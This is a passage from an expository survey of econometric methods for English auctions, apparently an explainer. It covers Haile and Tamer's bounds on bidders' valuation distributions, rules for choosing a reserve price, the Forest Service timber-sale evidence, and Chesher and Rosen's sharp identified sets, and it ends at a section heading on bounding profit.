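A seller has to announce one reserve, not an interval. Every reserve between $31.87 and $79.24 in the example is the best one under some distribution, but some are much riskier than others:

| Reserve | Lowest average revenue | Highest average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30.30 | $37.00 |
| $31.87 | $36.25 | $42.64 |
| $45.45 | $37.88 | $45.45 |
| $50.00 | $37.64 | $46.00 |
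| $79.24 | $19.10 | $39.77 |

Setting the reserve too low costs the seller little, because competition between bidders usually pushes the price above it, but setting it too high loses sales. Suzdaltsev describes the typical revenue curve as fairly flat below the best reserve and steep above it. Aryal and Kim (2012), in *A Point Decision For Partially Identified Auction Models*, simulated auctions and calculated Haile and Tamer's interval for each sample. Depending on the simulation, between 34 and 52 percent of the interval consisted of reserves that would earn less than having no reserve.

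A cautious seller might use the maximin rule, which picks the reserve with the highest worst-case revenue. The rule is easy to apply to bounds on F. At every reserve, revenue falls as F rises, so the worst case is always F<sub>U</sub> and the maximin reserve is the best reserve under F<sub>U</sub>. In the example, this is $45.45, where the lower profit curve peaks, and it guarantees her $37.88. A more optimistic seller might plan for F<sub>L</sub> and choose $55.56. Kim and colleagues, who faced a similar choice with online car auctions, call the decision a value judgment about ambiguity that more data cannot settle.

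The maximin reserve price depends heavily on what the seller knows. Suzdaltsev studies a seller who knows only the average valuation and either the highest possible valuation or a limit on the variance. With two or more bidders, the optimal reserve in the worst case is the seller's own value for the object, which is zero in the example. Bounds on the whole distribution let the seller set a higher reserve, because they guarantee that a certain share of bidders will pay more.

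Minimax regret is a less pessimistic rule. A seller's regret is how much more she would have earned if she had known F and set the best reserve. The rule is to choose the reserve whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the seller in the example considers only fixed reserves and allows every distribution between the bounds, that reserve is again $45.45. Her regret is then at most $5.27. It reaches that maximum if nobody's valuation lies between about $49 and $60, in which case a $60 reserve would have been better.

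The two rules can also give very different prices. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) gives an example with one buyer whose valuation could be anything from 1 to h dollars. If h is 100, the maximin price is $1, since any higher price might fail to sell, but the seller's regret is $99 if the buyer would have paid $100. To minimize her maximum regret, she instead draws a price at random between $36.79 and $100. Her regret is then at most $36.79 on average, but she earns nothing if the price exceeds the buyer's valuation.

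Bergemann and Schlag (2011), in *Robust monopoly pricing*, study a less extreme case, in which the seller knows only that demand is close to some model. Under both rules, she charges less than she would if she were certain of the model. According to the working-paper version, the maximin rule still gives a single price, while minimax regret always gives a random one. Many sellers would find a random reserve hard to justify to their bidders.

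Aryal and Kim adapt the maximin rule to a seller who has only a sample of winning bids. Their only assumption about bidding is that the winning bid is no higher than the highest valuation. The seller can learn the distribution of winning bids from her data, and she starts with a single prior belief about it. She cannot learn the gap between the winning bid and the highest valuation from her data, so she considers every prior belief about the gap consistent with the assumption. She then chooses the reserve that does best under the least favorable of these beliefs.

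Aryal and Kim prove that the least favorable belief is always that there is no gap between the winning bid and the highest valuation, which simplifies the calculation. The seller should therefore treat each winning bid as the highest valuation, update her beliefs about its distribution using the data, and pick the reserve with the highest expected revenue. Because this expectation averages over her remaining uncertainty, the rule accounts for the small size of her sample. With unlimited data, the rule gives the maximin reserve for the upper bound on F that comes from winning bids alone.

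The rule can be quite conservative. Suppose two bidders have valuations spread evenly between $0 and $100 and bid as in the button auction model. The best reserve is $50. A seller who treats the winning bids as the highest valuations will choose $29.29, even with unlimited data. She earns $38.56 on average, compared with $41.67 at the best reserve and $33.33 with no reserve, so she misses a little over a third of the possible gain. If she also had the losing bids, Haile and Tamer's bounds would identify F exactly and she would choose $50.

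In Aryal and Kim's simulations, the rule usually chose reserves in the region where revenue was still rising. With 100 auctions and roughly exponential valuations, it earned about 20 percent more than the average over Haile and Tamer's interval when there were three bidders, and 4 percent more when there were five. The published version, *A point decision for partially identified auction models* (2013), also reports gains over the midpoint of the interval. Neither comparison is very demanding, since Haile and Tamer never suggested choosing at random or taking the midpoint, and the worst reserves are at the top of the interval. A better test would compare the rule with the maximin reserve under bounds that use all the bids.

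### Predicting revenue from past reserves

A seller who has already tried different reserves may not need to know F. To predict what a $50 reserve would earn, she can look at what she earned when she set one. Canen and Song (2026), in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, work out when this is valid. The difficulty is that bidders change their strategies when the rules change, so a relationship in past data may not hold under a new policy.

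The general result can be applied to first-price sealed-bid auctions, in which the highest bidder pays her own bid. Suppose that bidders know the reserve, valuations are private and independent, and there is only one equilibrium of the relevant kind. Bidders who face a $50 reserve under the new policy will then bid in the same way as bidders who faced one before, because they are in the same position. The seller can predict the distribution of revenue by taking past auctions of similar objects that had the new reserve and averaging over the kinds of object she sells.

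This only works if past reserves were unrelated to bidders' valuations after accounting for the object's recorded characteristics. Otherwise the analyst might attribute revenue to a high reserve when it came from a better object. The approach also assumes equilibrium in both past and future auctions, whereas Haile and Tamer assume it only in future ones.

The new reserve must also lie within the support of the data, meaning that the seller must have used reserves like it for objects with the same characteristics. If she hasn't, the method gives only bounds. Suppose she plans to raise every reserve by $10, and in 15 percent of her auctions this creates a combination of reserve and characteristics that isn't in her records. Since revenue in those auctions could be anything, her prediction for the probability that revenue exceeds $80 becomes a range 15 percentage points wide. If the new reserve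 were outside the support in every auction, the range would run from 0 to 1.

The support condition would be a serious obstacle in the timber sales. Haile and Tamer report that the recorded characteristics of a tract almost completely determined the Forest Service's reserve, so reserves varied little among similar tracts. A seller who has never set a reserve is even worse off, because she has no past auctions with a $50 reserve to look at and has to predict the effect of a reserve from F.

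## How did the method perform in simulations and in timber auctions?

Haile and Tamer tested their bounds on simulated auctions, where they could check the estimates against the true valuation distribution. They then used the bounds to ask whether the Forest Service's reserve prices for timber were too low.

### Simulated auctions

Each simulated auction had six bidders with independent valuations. In most experiments the valuations followed a lognormal distribution, which has many moderate values and a long tail of high ones. As in the earlier example, the seller asked randomly chosen bidders to raise the standing bid by one increment or drop out. The increment was usually 5 percent of the standing bid or 1, whichever was larger. In some experiments, a bidder who agreed to bid had a one-in-four chance of jumping to a random amount between the lowest permitted bid and her valuation. Haile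 and Tamer ran each experiment 500 times, with samples of 25 to 200 auctions.

The bounds worked well even with 25 auctions, though they were wider than with 200. The main difficulty in small samples is that the lowest of several estimated upper limits tends to be too low by chance. With the simplest estimates, the upper and lower bounds crossed over a noticeable stretch in 16 to 33 percent of samples. Smoothing the minimum and maximum cut this to 3 percent or less. Larger bid increments and more frequent jump bids widened the bounds, because both move bids further from those in the button auction model. Valuation distributions with quite different shapes gave similar results.

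The simulated bidders obeyed Assumptions 1 and 2 by design, so the experiments test how wide the bounds are and how well they perform in small samples, but not what happens when an assumption is false.

### Estimators that assume the button auction model

Haile and Tamer used the same simulated bids to test two estimators that economists already used for English auctions. Both assume the button auction model is correct, but they use different bids from the simulated data.

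The losing-bid estimator, which Stephen Donald and Harry Paarsch proposed in 1996, ignores the winning bid and treats every losing bid as the loser's valuation. Haile and Tamer gave this method an advantage by assuming the correct lognormal family, which an analyst would not know in practice. Even so, with 200 auctions and no jump bids, the true distribution lay outside the 90 percent confidence band over most of its range. Most of the error comes from the lower-ranked bids, which are often far below the bidders' valuations, so treating them as valuations makes low valuations look more common than they are. Jump bidding made the estimates worse.

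The winning-bid estimator ignores the losing bids and treats the winning bid as the second-highest valuation. Without jump bids, it was very accurate for the upper 70 percent of valuations. It was weaker for the lowest 30 percent, because the second-highest of six valuations falls in that range in only about one auction in 90. A sample of 200 auctions contains about two such cases, and a sample of 50 often contains none. That weakness matters for setting reserve prices, because the best reserve in this experiment was at the 30th percentile. With jump bids, the true distribution often lay outside the 90 percent band.

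The winning-bid estimator can become less accurate when bidding moves closer to the button auction model. In one experiment with jump bids, Haile and Tamer cut the increment from 5 percent of the standing bid to 0.05 percent, and the estimates moved further from the truth. With the larger increment, two errors had partly cancelled out. Suppose the second-highest valuation is $100. With a $5 increment, bidding may stop at $96, because the rival would have to offer $101 to continue. A jump by the winner may instead take the price to $110. An analyst who treats both prices as second-highest valuations underestimates the valuation in the first case and overestimates it in the second. If the increment is a few cents, bidding can no longer stop at $96, but the winner can still jump to $110, so the estimated valuations are too high on average.

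The button auction model can also produce an estimate outside Haile and Tamer's bounds, however large the sample. In the earlier two-bidder example, treating the winning bid as the second-highest valuation gave an F(100) of 0.20, and the three-bidder auctions gave 0.25. An analyst who trusts the model would attribute the difference to chance and report an average of the two, such as 0.225. But the bounds from the same bids are 0.25 and 0.30. The average is too low because both figures are only lower limits on F(100), so F(100) must be at least the larger one, 0.25.

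### Reserve prices in the simulations

Even with 200 auctions and no jump bids, when the bounds on F were narrow, the bounds on the best reserve were wide:

| Lognormal parameters (mean and standard deviation of log valuations) | Best reserve | Share of valuations below it | Average estimated bounds on the best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0.5 | 42.1 | 30% | 28.4 to 67.7 |
| 3 and 1 | 27.2 | 62% | 17.2 to 50.3 |
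| 5 and 0.25 | 112.6 | 13% | 82.9 to 152.8 |

Haile and Tamer take this as a sign that policy advice can be sensitive to small differences in F. But the width of the range has little effect on revenue here. In the first row, the seller earns about 78 on average without a reserve. The best reserve adds less than 0.01, because with six bidders the price nearly always passes 42.1 anyway. A reserve of 67.7, at the top of the range, would lower revenue by about 3 percent. So a seller with six bidders and no use for the object could do without a reserve. Her choice matters more if she has few bidders or if selling the object costs her something, as it does in the timber sales.

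### Choosing the timber sales

The buyer of a Forest Service timber contract must harvest all the timber it covers by a deadline. The bidders are mostly sawmills, wood-product conglomerates and independent loggers. Haile and Tamer needed sales in which these bidders plausibly had independent private values. A sale instead has a common-value element if bidders have private information about something that affects everyone's valuation, such as how much timber is on the tract. Each bidder can then learn from her rivals' bids and may change her mind about what the contract is worth.

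Haile and Tamer therefore kept only "scaled" sales, in which bidders name a price per unit of each species and the winner pays for the timber she actually cuts. If the tract holds less timber than expected, she pays less, so bidders have little reason to survey the tract and usually don't. They also kept only contracts from after 1981 that lasted a year or less. Longer contracts leave more time to resell the timber, and a bidder who might resell it has to consider what it is worth to others. They dropped salvage sales, sales reserved for small firms and contracts that required the buyer to build roads. The remaining differences between bidders should come mostly from their own circumstances, such as orders they have to fill and stocks of uncut timber they already own.

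Tracts also differ in ways that every bidder can see. Before each sale, the Forest Service published estimates of the timber's volume, its selling value after processing, and the costs of harvesting and manufacturing. Haile and Tamer calculated the bounds for tracts with similar selling values and costs, sold in similar years. They also matched tracts on species mix, zone and the amount of timber recently sold in the region. They matched on the number of bidders too, because earlier work on other national forests had found that better tracts attracted more bidders in ways the records did not explain.

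### Narrow bounds on valuations

The top two bids were usually close in these sales, with 90% of the gaps below about $2,050. The bounds on F for an average tract were therefore narrow, and their shape suggested a roughly lognormal distribution.

Haile and Tamer also estimated how the median valuation varies with a tract's characteristics, assuming a straight-line relationship. A contract should be worth roughly the timber's selling value minus the costs of harvesting and manufacturing, so an extra dollar of selling value should add about a dollar to valuations, and an extra dollar of either cost should subtract about a dollar. The estimates were $0.61 to $0.71 for selling value, −$0.81 to −$0.85 for manufacturing cost and −$0.51 to −$0.54 for harvesting cost. Haile and Tamer call these close to the prediction, although the harvesting cost estimates are only about half the predicted size.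 All the estimates have the expected sign, and the ranges are narrow.

Each additional bidder was associated with a median valuation $0.81 to $1.23 higher. If the number of bidders varied for reasons unrelated to a tract's value, private values would imply no effect. Common values would imply a negative effect, because winning against more rivals is stronger evidence that the winner has overestimated the tract's value. The small positive estimate is consistent with private values, but it also suggests that better tracts attract more bidders for reasons missing from the records.

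### Were the reserves too low?

Critics had long argued that the Forest Service's reserve prices were so low that they subsidized the timber industry. Some sales did not cover the cost of administering the contract. The Forest Service had aims besides profit, including forest health and a steady supply of timber, and its policy was to sell at least 85 percent of the volume it offered. In a 1995 report, it argued that it was "nearly impossible to use sale records" to tell which tracts would have sold under different reserve prices.

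To estimate the most profitable reserve, Haile and Tamer needed v<sub>0</sub>, the cost to the Forest Service of letting someone harvest the tract. One official estimate for the region put the cost of the timber program at $85 to $113 per thousand board feet (a board foot is a square foot of wood one inch thick). An official nationwide study suggested cost-based reserves of $18 to $47. Both include some costs the Forest Service has already paid by the time of the sale and leave out environmental damage. Haile and Tamer therefore tried values from $20 to $120. For each value, they calculated bounds on the best reserve and simulated profits with the reserve at the lower bound, the midpoint and the upper bound.

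All amounts in the table below are in 1983 dollars per thousand board feet. Each range in the last four columns covers the results under the two bounds on F.

| Cost (v<sub>0</sub>) | Bounds on best reserve | Change in profit, lowest reserve | Change in profit, middle reserve | Change in profit, highest reserve | Chance of no bid, middle reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $62.40 to $109.65 | −$2.78 to $6.96 | −$2.74 to $6.67 | −$18.57 to $1.74 | 7–12% |
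| $40 | $74.93 to $109.65 | −$0.61 to $7.64 | −$1.14 to $7.61 | −$10.04 to $6.30 | 11–18% |
| $60 | $85.67 to $121.11 | $1.92 to $9.23 | $3.14 to $12.04 | −$6.05 to $7.21 | 15–28% |
| $80 | $98.20 to $126.48 | $7.63 to $13.65 | $6.82 to $15.03 | $0.96 to $10.44 | 28–46% |
| $100 | $111.09 to $134.00 | $15.94 to $20.09 | $16.87 to $21.65 | $14.30 to $17.00 | 45–60% |
| $120 | $144.74 to $167.29 | $31.31 to $32.06 | $31.64 to $33.72 | $28.87 to $31.56 | 84–89% |

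The actual reserve averaged about $54, below the most profitable reserve at every cost in the table. Haile and Tamer found that this holds even if the harvest costs the Forest Service nothing. In that case, however, the lower bound on the most profitable reserve is only slightly above $54, and sampling error might explain the difference.

How much a higher reserve would have raised profits depends on the cost of the harvest. The average sale brought in $92.08. If the harvest cost $20, the average profit was $72.08, and none of the three reserves would raise it by as much as 10 percent. The highest would cut it by a quarter if F follows F<sub>U</sub>. If the harvest cost $80, the average profit was only $12.08, and the middle reserve would raise it by more than half and might more than double it. If the harvest cost $120, the average sale lost $27.92, and the reserves in that row would avoid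 most of the loss by leaving at least 84 percent of tracts unsold.

The profit figures compare simulated revenue with the revenue the Forest Service actually received, so an apparent gain may not come entirely from a higher reserve price. If the cost is $20 and F follows F<sub>L</sub>, for example, a reserve of $62.40 appears to add $6.96 to profit. But that reserve could raise the price only on tracts with exactly one bidder willing to pay it, and by at most $8.40. Almost every tract would still get a bid under F<sub>L</sub>, so with three to eight bidders, fewer than one tract in ten would have exactly one willing bidder. The higher reserve therefore adds less than $1. The rest of the $6.96 arises because F<sub>L</sub>, the most optimistic distribution within the bounds, implies higher revenue than the sales produced.

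Comparing two reserves under the same F avoids this problem. With a cost of $20, raising the reserve from $62.40 to $86.02 changes profit by less than $0.30 under either bound, while raising it further to $109.65 loses about $5 under F<sub>L</sub> and $16 under F<sub>U</sub>. With a cost of $80, based on the table, raising the reserve from $62.40 to $98.20 adds roughly $7 under F<sub>L</sub> and $9 under F<sub>U</sub>, partly because the Forest Service stops selling timber for less than it costs. The case for a much higher reserve is therefore strong only if the harvest is expensive.

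In a later review of the result, Athey and Haile put more emphasis on how small the gains are. They conclude that setting the reserve exactly right may matter little in these auctions, as long as it exceeds the seller's cost. Studies of sealed-bid timber sales support this conclusion. *Nonparametric inference on counterfactuals in first-price auctions* (2021) examined Forest Service sales between 1974 and 1989, treating them as having no reserve, and found that the best reserve would have raised revenue by a statistically significant but fairly small amount. *Quantile regression methods for first-price auctions* (2019) found that expected revenue for a typical timber auction was flat over a wide range of reserves around the best one.

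The estimates are also relevant to the Forest Service's claim about its records, at least for average tracts. Even under F<sub>U</sub>, a reserve of $86, about 60 percent above the actual average, would leave only 12 percent of such tracts without a bid. The Forest Service could therefore have raised its reserves substantially without breaking its 85 percent rule. Whether it should have done so depends on how much it valued its other aims, which cannot be inferred from the bids.

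### Private values and independence

Assumptions 1 and 2 are fairly plausible for these sales, because every bidder was in the room throughout and could answer any bid. The main exception would be collusion, which Haile and Tamer assume did not occur. Members of a bidding ring let one another win at prices they are willing to beat, which violates Assumption 2 and can make the lower bound on F too high. Athey and Haile describe a study of timber sales in Idaho and Montana that found less aggressive bidding in English auctions than competition would predict. Collusion among sawmills in a quarter of those auctions could explain the difference. The same study found no such problem in California.

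The conclusion about reserves depends more on the assumptions about valuations. Choosing scaled sales and short contracts makes private values more plausible but does not guarantee them. Athey and Haile cite evidence that errors in the Forest Service's volume estimates introduce a common-value element into scaled sales, since some bidders may know about the errors. But they also report preliminary tests in which common values seemed unimportant for some types of timber contract.

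Independence is harder to defend, because it requires the records to include everything that makes a tract more valuable to all bidders. Haile and Tamer's estimated bounds crossed when they compared less similar tracts, so differences between tracts clearly matter in these data. The bounds did not cross when they compared more similar tracts, but that is only mildly reassuring. In *Identification and Inference in Ascending Auctions With Correlated Private Values*, Aradillas-López, Gandhi and Quint (2013) applied a different method to a sample of Oregon timber sales. They found that valuations remained correlated after they controlled for many characteristics, and that the best reserve price was substantially lower than under independence.

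Correlation therefore weakens the claim that a $54 reserve was too low, but only if the harvest was cheap. Quint (2023) explains in *Recurring Themes in Auction Theory and Mechanism Design* that when private values may be correlated, the winning bids alone are consistent with a best reserve anywhere from v<sub>0</sub> to the best reserve under independence. A $54 reserve might have been too high if the harvest cost $20, but it was too low if the harvest cost $80, however strongly the valuations were correlated. At that cost, the Forest Service would have lost money on any timber it sold for less than $80.

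## Do the bounds use all the information in the data?

Haile and Tamer's bounds contain the true valuation distribution whenever their assumptions hold. Haile and Tamer could not determine whether the bounds can also contain distributions that the data rule out. Andrew Chesher and Adam Rosen later showed that they can, because the bounds don't use information about which bids came from the same auction.

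### What Haile and Tamer proved

An analyst calculates the bounds from the bids of each rank separately. She needs to know, for example, how often the winning bid is at or below $100 and how often the losing bid is at or below $80, but not how often both happen in the same auction. If this last piece of information made no difference, the bounds would be sharp. To prove sharpness, Haile and Tamer would have had to show that every distribution between the bounds can produce the observed joint distribution of bids (how often each combination of bids occurs) without any bidder violating Assumption 1 or 2.

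Haile and Tamer proved a weaker result. With three bidders and no minimum increment, any valuation distribution between the bounds can reproduce the distributions of the lowest, middle and winning bids, each considered separately. In their construction, the lowest bid depends only on the lowest valuation. The middle bid is a weighted average of the lowest bid and the middle valuation, so it never exceeds the middle valuation. The winning bid is a weighted average of the two highest valuations, so it is low enough to satisfy Assumption 1 and high enough to satisfy Assumption 2. They then choose the weights to fit the data.

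These rules create a particular relationship between the three bids, but the bids in the data may be related differently. Haile and Tamer expected that bidders would have to randomize to match any possible relationship, and that a general proof would need new mathematics. They still thought the bounds might be sharp, because Assumptions 1 and 2 did not appear to restrict how bids are correlated.

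### Two records with the same bounds

The assumptions do restrict how bids are related, as an auction with two bidders and no minimum increment shows. The lower valuation is at least the losing bid, by Assumption 1, and at most the winning bid, by Assumption 2. The two bids together therefore give a range for the lower valuation in that auction.

Suppose two sellers have each held many such auctions. In the table, "$80 to $100" means above $80 and at or below $100.

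| Losing bid | Winning bid | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $80 | Up to $80 | 10% | 10% |
| Up to $80 | $80 to $100 | 0% | 35% |
| Up to $80 | Above $100 | 35% | 0% |
| $80 to $100 | $80 to $100 | 50% | 15% |
| $80 to $100 | Above $100 | 0% | 35% |
| Above $100 | Above $100 | 5% | 5% |

In both records, 45 percent of losing bids are at or below $80, and 60 percent of winning bids are at or below $100. The other shares that enter Haile and Tamer's formulas at these two prices are also the same. Both sellers therefore get the same pointwise bounds, which are 0.05 to 0.26 for F(80) and 0.37 to 0.77 for F(100).

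One distribution within the bounds is as high as they allow at $80 (F(80) = 0.26) and as low as they allow at $100 (F(100) = 0.37). Under this distribution, the lower of two valuations is at or below $80 in 45 percent of auctions and at or below $100 in 60 percent, so it is between $80 and $100 in only 15 percent.

That is impossible in Record A. Both bids are between $80 and $100 in half of its auctions, and in each of those the lower valuation must be between $80 and $100 too. Record A therefore rules out this distribution, even though it lies within the bounds. In Record B, both bids are between $80 and $100 in only 15 percent of auctions, which is the most that the distribution allows. Haile and Tamer's proof did not distinguish between these cases, because it matched the losing bids and the winning bids separately.

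### Restrictions on shape

Record A requires the distribution of the lower valuation to rise by at least 0.50 between $80 and $100. In terms of F, this means

[1 − F(80)]² − [1 − F(100)]² ≥ 0.50.

The inequality restricts the shape of F as well as its level. The pointwise bounds allow F(100) to be 0.37 whatever F(80) is. Under the new inequality, F(100) can be 0.37 only if F(80) is at its minimum of 0.05. If F(80) is 0.10, F(100) must be at least 0.44. This rules out a curve that is at the upper bound at $80 and stays nearly flat until it meets the lower bound at $100.

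The same reasoning works for any number of bidders n and any two prices x < y. If there is no increment and the top two bids are both between x and y, so is the second-highest valuation. Therefore

Pr(b<sub>n−1:n</sub> > x and b<sub>n:n</sub> ≤ y) ≤ F<sub>n−1:n</sub>(y) − F<sub>n−1:n</sub>(x).

Other combinations of bids give further inequalities. For example, suppose the lower valuation is at or below $80 and the higher one is at or below $100. By Assumption 1, the losing bid must then be at or below $80 and the winning bid at or below $100. This is true of only 10 percent of the auctions in Record A, so

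F(100)² − [F(100) − F(80)]² ≤ 0.10.

The left-hand side is the probability that both valuations are at or below $100, minus the probability that both are between $80 and $100.

Together, the two inequalities also lower the upper limit on F(80). If F(80) were 0.15, the first would require F(100) to be at least 0.53 and the second at most 0.41. The highest value of F(80) that satisfies both is about 0.12, less than half the pointwise limit of 0.26.

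The lower bound does not improve in the same way. With two bidders and no increment, the loser might have valued the object at exactly the winning bid in every auction. In that case, the valuation distribution is Haile and Tamer's lower bound, which fits any joint distribution of bids. Joint data from two-bidder auctions can therefore raise the seller's worst-case revenue but cannot change her best-case revenue.

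### A reserve of $80 or $100

The extra information can decide which reserve price is better. Suppose the seller with Record A has no use for the object and is choosing between reserves of $80 and $100. By the earlier revenue formula, the advantage of the lower reserve is

R(80) − R(100) = 80[1 − F(80)²] − 100[1 − F(100)²] + ∫<sub>80</sub><sup>100</sup> [1 − F(v)]² dv.

The integral is at least 20[1 − F(100)]² and at most 20[1 − F(80)]², because F can only rise between the two prices.

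Under the distribution with F(80) = 0.26 and F(100) = 0.37, the $100 reserve earns between $0.83 and $3.83 more than the $80 reserve. Few bidders have valuations between the two prices, so the higher reserve loses few sales. The $80 reserve earns more under other distributions within the pointwise bounds, so a seller who knows only those bounds cannot tell which reserve is better.

Every distribution that satisfies the first new inequality and the pointwise bounds gives the $80 reserve an advantage of at least $1.30. A seller who uses the joint distribution of bids can therefore sometimes rule out reserves inside Haile and Tamer's interval.

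### Checking every region

Chesher and Rosen's general method extends the reasoning about Record A to every combination of bids. An analyst proposes a valuation distribution F and tests whether it could have produced the data.

She begins by finding the set of valuations that each auction's bids allow. If the losing bid is $85 and the winning bid is $95, the set contains every pair in which the lower valuation is between $85 and $95 and the higher valuation is at least $95. An auction with different bids has a different set.

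She then chooses a region, which is any collection of valuation pairs, such as all pairs whose lower valuation is between $80 and $100. The set from the $85 and $95 bids lies entirely inside this region. The true valuations are in the set, so they are in the region too. The share of auctions whose sets lie entirely inside a region cannot exceed the region's probability under F. In Record A, that share is 50 percent for this region, but the region's probability under the excluded distribution was only 15 percent.

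Haile and Tamer's bounds come from applying the test to particular regions. Taking all pairs whose lower valuation is above $80 gives their upper bound on F(80) from the losing bids, and taking all pairs whose lower valuation is at or below $100 gives their lower bound on F(100). Their bounds don't use regions that combine conditions, such as a lower valuation above $80 but no higher than $100.

A distribution that fails the test for even one region could not have produced the data. Less obviously, a distribution that passes for every region could have. The problem resembles assigning workers to jobs when only certain workers can do each job. Every job can be filled exactly when no group of jobs has fewer suitable workers than jobs. Here, each auction must be assigned a pair of valuations from its own set, and F determines how many pairs of each kind are available. If no group of auctions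 requires more pairs than F provides, the analyst can assign every auction a pair that obeys both assumptions. The distributions that pass every test therefore make up the sharp identified set.

Mathematicians call a set that varies by chance from one auction to the next a random set. The inequality for each region is known as Artstein's inequality. Zvi Artstein proved in 1983 that passing every test is enough. Because his theorem is general, Chesher and Rosen did not have to construct bidding rules, which Haile and Tamer had been unable to do.

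Molinari also uses Artstein's theorem but starts from the set of bids that are possible given the bidders' valuations. The share of auctions with bids in some range cannot exceed the probability that the valuations allow bids in that range. The same logic applies in the market-entry game.

### Percentiles instead of dollars

Chesher and Rosen simplify the tests by converting valuations into percentiles. A bidder's percentile is F evaluated at her valuation, so a bidder with the median valuation is at 0.5. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever F is, and with independent private values they are also independent of one another. The probability of each region of percentiles is therefore the same for every F that the analyst tests, and F matters only for converting the bids into percentiles.

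One of their examples has two bidders, and the proposed F puts the losing bid at the 20th percentile and the winning bid at the 60th. The lower valuation must then be between those percentiles, and the higher one must be above the 60th. Two independent draws from F satisfy this with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 32 percent.

The analyst usually does not need to know which bidder made which bid. Chesher and Rosen prove that sorting the bids from lowest to highest loses no information if the bids are exchangeable, meaning that relabeling the bidders would not change their joint distribution. With five bidders, sorting reduces the number of sets she has to combine by a factor of 120, the number of ways to order five people. If she can identify bidders who behave differently, such as sawmills and loggers, sorting their bids together may discard useful information.

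*Identification of the distribution of valuations in an incomplete model* (Chesher and Rosen, 2015) first derived the sharp identified set for auctions with independent private values. Chesher and Rosen published the result in a more general paper, *Generalized Instrumental Variable Models* (2017). An instrumental variable is an observed variable that is unrelated, in some specified sense, to the unobserved causes of an outcome. In the standard linear model, once the analyst has chosen parameter values, she can calculate the unobserved part exactly, because it is whatever the observed variables leave unexplained.

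The generalized version covers models in which an economist can only narrow the unobserved part down to a set. *Generalized Instrumental Variable Models, Methods, and Applications* (Chesher and Rosen, 2019) gives the example of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone works. If a person works, the economist knows that the unobserved part is above some threshold, but not by how much. In auctions, the unobserved part is the bidders' valuations, and the bids narrow these down to a set. The framework gives sharp results for all such models, so economists do not need a new proof of sharpness for each one.

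### How much narrower are the results?

Chesher and Rosen found in a two-bidder example in the 2017 paper that the sharp set was smaller than the set allowed by Haile and Tamer's bounds. A second example, in Chesher and Rosen's paper on auctions with heterogeneity, measures how the bounds change as an analyst adds inequalities. It bounds the effects of an object's characteristics on valuations rather than F itself, and it allows valuations to be correlated.

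Each simulated auction has three bidders and an object with two recorded characteristics. One extra unit of the first characteristic lowers the logarithm of every valuation by 1, and one extra unit of the second raises it by 1. The seller repeatedly picks a random bidder, who bids a random fraction of the way from the standing bid to her valuation. That fraction also depends on the object's characteristics, so an analyst who simply compared bids for different objects could get the characteristics' effects on valuations wrong.

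Chesher and Rosen simulated 10,000 auctions and tested a grid of possible pairs of effects. They first used 53 inequalities built from six price levels, then 253 built from eleven.

| Number of inequalities | First effect (true value −1) | Second effect (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | −1.263 to −0.777 | 0.801 to 1.268 |
| 253 | −1.251 to −0.812 | 0.833 to 1.226 |

Using almost five times as many inequalities narrowed the range for the first effect by about 10 percent and the range for the second by about 16 percent. The smaller collection already established the sign and rough size of both effects. The results with 253 inequalities are still not sharp, since there are infinitely many more to check, and the example does not show how much narrower the sharp ranges would be.

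### Why economists still use the simpler bounds

The number of regions grows quickly. If an analyst sorts bids from two-bidder auctions into just ten price ranges, there are 55 combinations of losing and winning ranges, and 2<sup>55</sup>, or about 36 quadrillion, ways to group them. She can skip many of these groups. For example, if two sets of valuations do not overlap, testing them together adds nothing to testing them separately. But when bids can take any value, infinitely many tests remain.

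The analyst also has to repeat the tests for every distribution she considers. Haile and Tamer's formulas give the limits on F(100) directly from the bids, without a search. The new inequalities link the value of F at one price to its value at others, so she has to search over whole curves. She cannot fully describe the sharp set with an upper and a lower curve, because some distributions between those curves are not in the set. To bound revenue, she has to search the set again for the distributions that give the lowest and highest revenue.

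Kim and colleagues faced this problem in their 2026 study of car auctions. They characterized the sharp set for sequential auctions and showed that it includes inequalities like the one for Record A. But they considered the calculation too demanding and used simpler bounds for their estimates.

The analyst can reduce the work by assuming that F belongs to a family described by a few numbers, such as the lognormal distributions. The search is then over those numbers instead of all possible curves. *Indirect inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models* (2026) uses a version of Haile and Tamer's auction with this restriction as one of its examples. Indirect inference compares the model with the data through a simpler auxiliary model, such as a linear regression, which need not be correct. How much information this keeps depends on the auxiliary model. Restricting F loses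 some of the robustness that motivated Haile and Tamer's approach, because the true distribution may not belong to the chosen family.

An analyst can instead keep F unrestricted and add a few of the joint inequalities to the pointwise bounds. In Record A, one was enough to settle the choice between the two reserves. The resulting bounds are not sharp, but they are still correct if the assumptions hold, because leaving out an inequality can only enlarge the set of possible distributions.

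The lack of sharpness does not undermine conclusions that economists have already drawn from the simpler bounds, because the sharp set lies within those bounds. If every distribution between Haile and Tamer's bounds implies that a reserve was too low, so does every distribution in the sharp set. A sharp analysis can add little when the simpler bounds are already narrow, as they were for valuations in the timber sales. It can add more when the top two bids are often far apart, because there are then more distributions that the joint data could exclude.

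## What if valuations are correlated, bidders differ or entry is selective?

Haile and Tamer dropped the button auction model but kept independence, which can be the less believable assumption. Independence fails, for example, if bidders at a timber sale can all see that a tract is near a good road but the records omit this. Economists have since found ways to do without independence, mostly by bounding the seller's profit directly instead of bounding F first.

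### What prices reveal without independence

The seller in the earlier example faces two bidders whose valuations are independent and spread evenly between $0 and $100. Without a reserve, the price averages $33.33 and is at or below $50 in 75 percent of auctions. In a quarter of auctions, neither bidder is willing to pay $50.

The same prices would arise if the two bidders always had identical valuations. Both valuations would then be below $50 in three quarters of auctions, so the item would go unsold in those auctions if the reserve were $50. That reserve raises average revenue to $41.67 if valuations are independent, but cuts it to $16.67 if they are identical.

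As Chesher and Rosen note, Susan Athey and Philip Haile proved in 2002 that correlated private values are not identified in English auctions, even if everyone bids as in the button auction model. More data of the same kind would not help, because we never observe how much higher the winner would have bid. If valuations are independent, we can use the losers' valuations to learn about the winner's, since they all come from the same F. Without independence, the winner's valuation could be barely above the last loser's or far above it.

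Valuations may be correlated because bidders know about a feature of the object that the analyst cannot see, or because their tastes are alike. The cause makes no difference here. Quint points out that these are different models in a first-price auction, where bidders act on what they know about their rivals, but that the analyst cannot use bids in an English auction to tell them apart.

### Bounding profit instead

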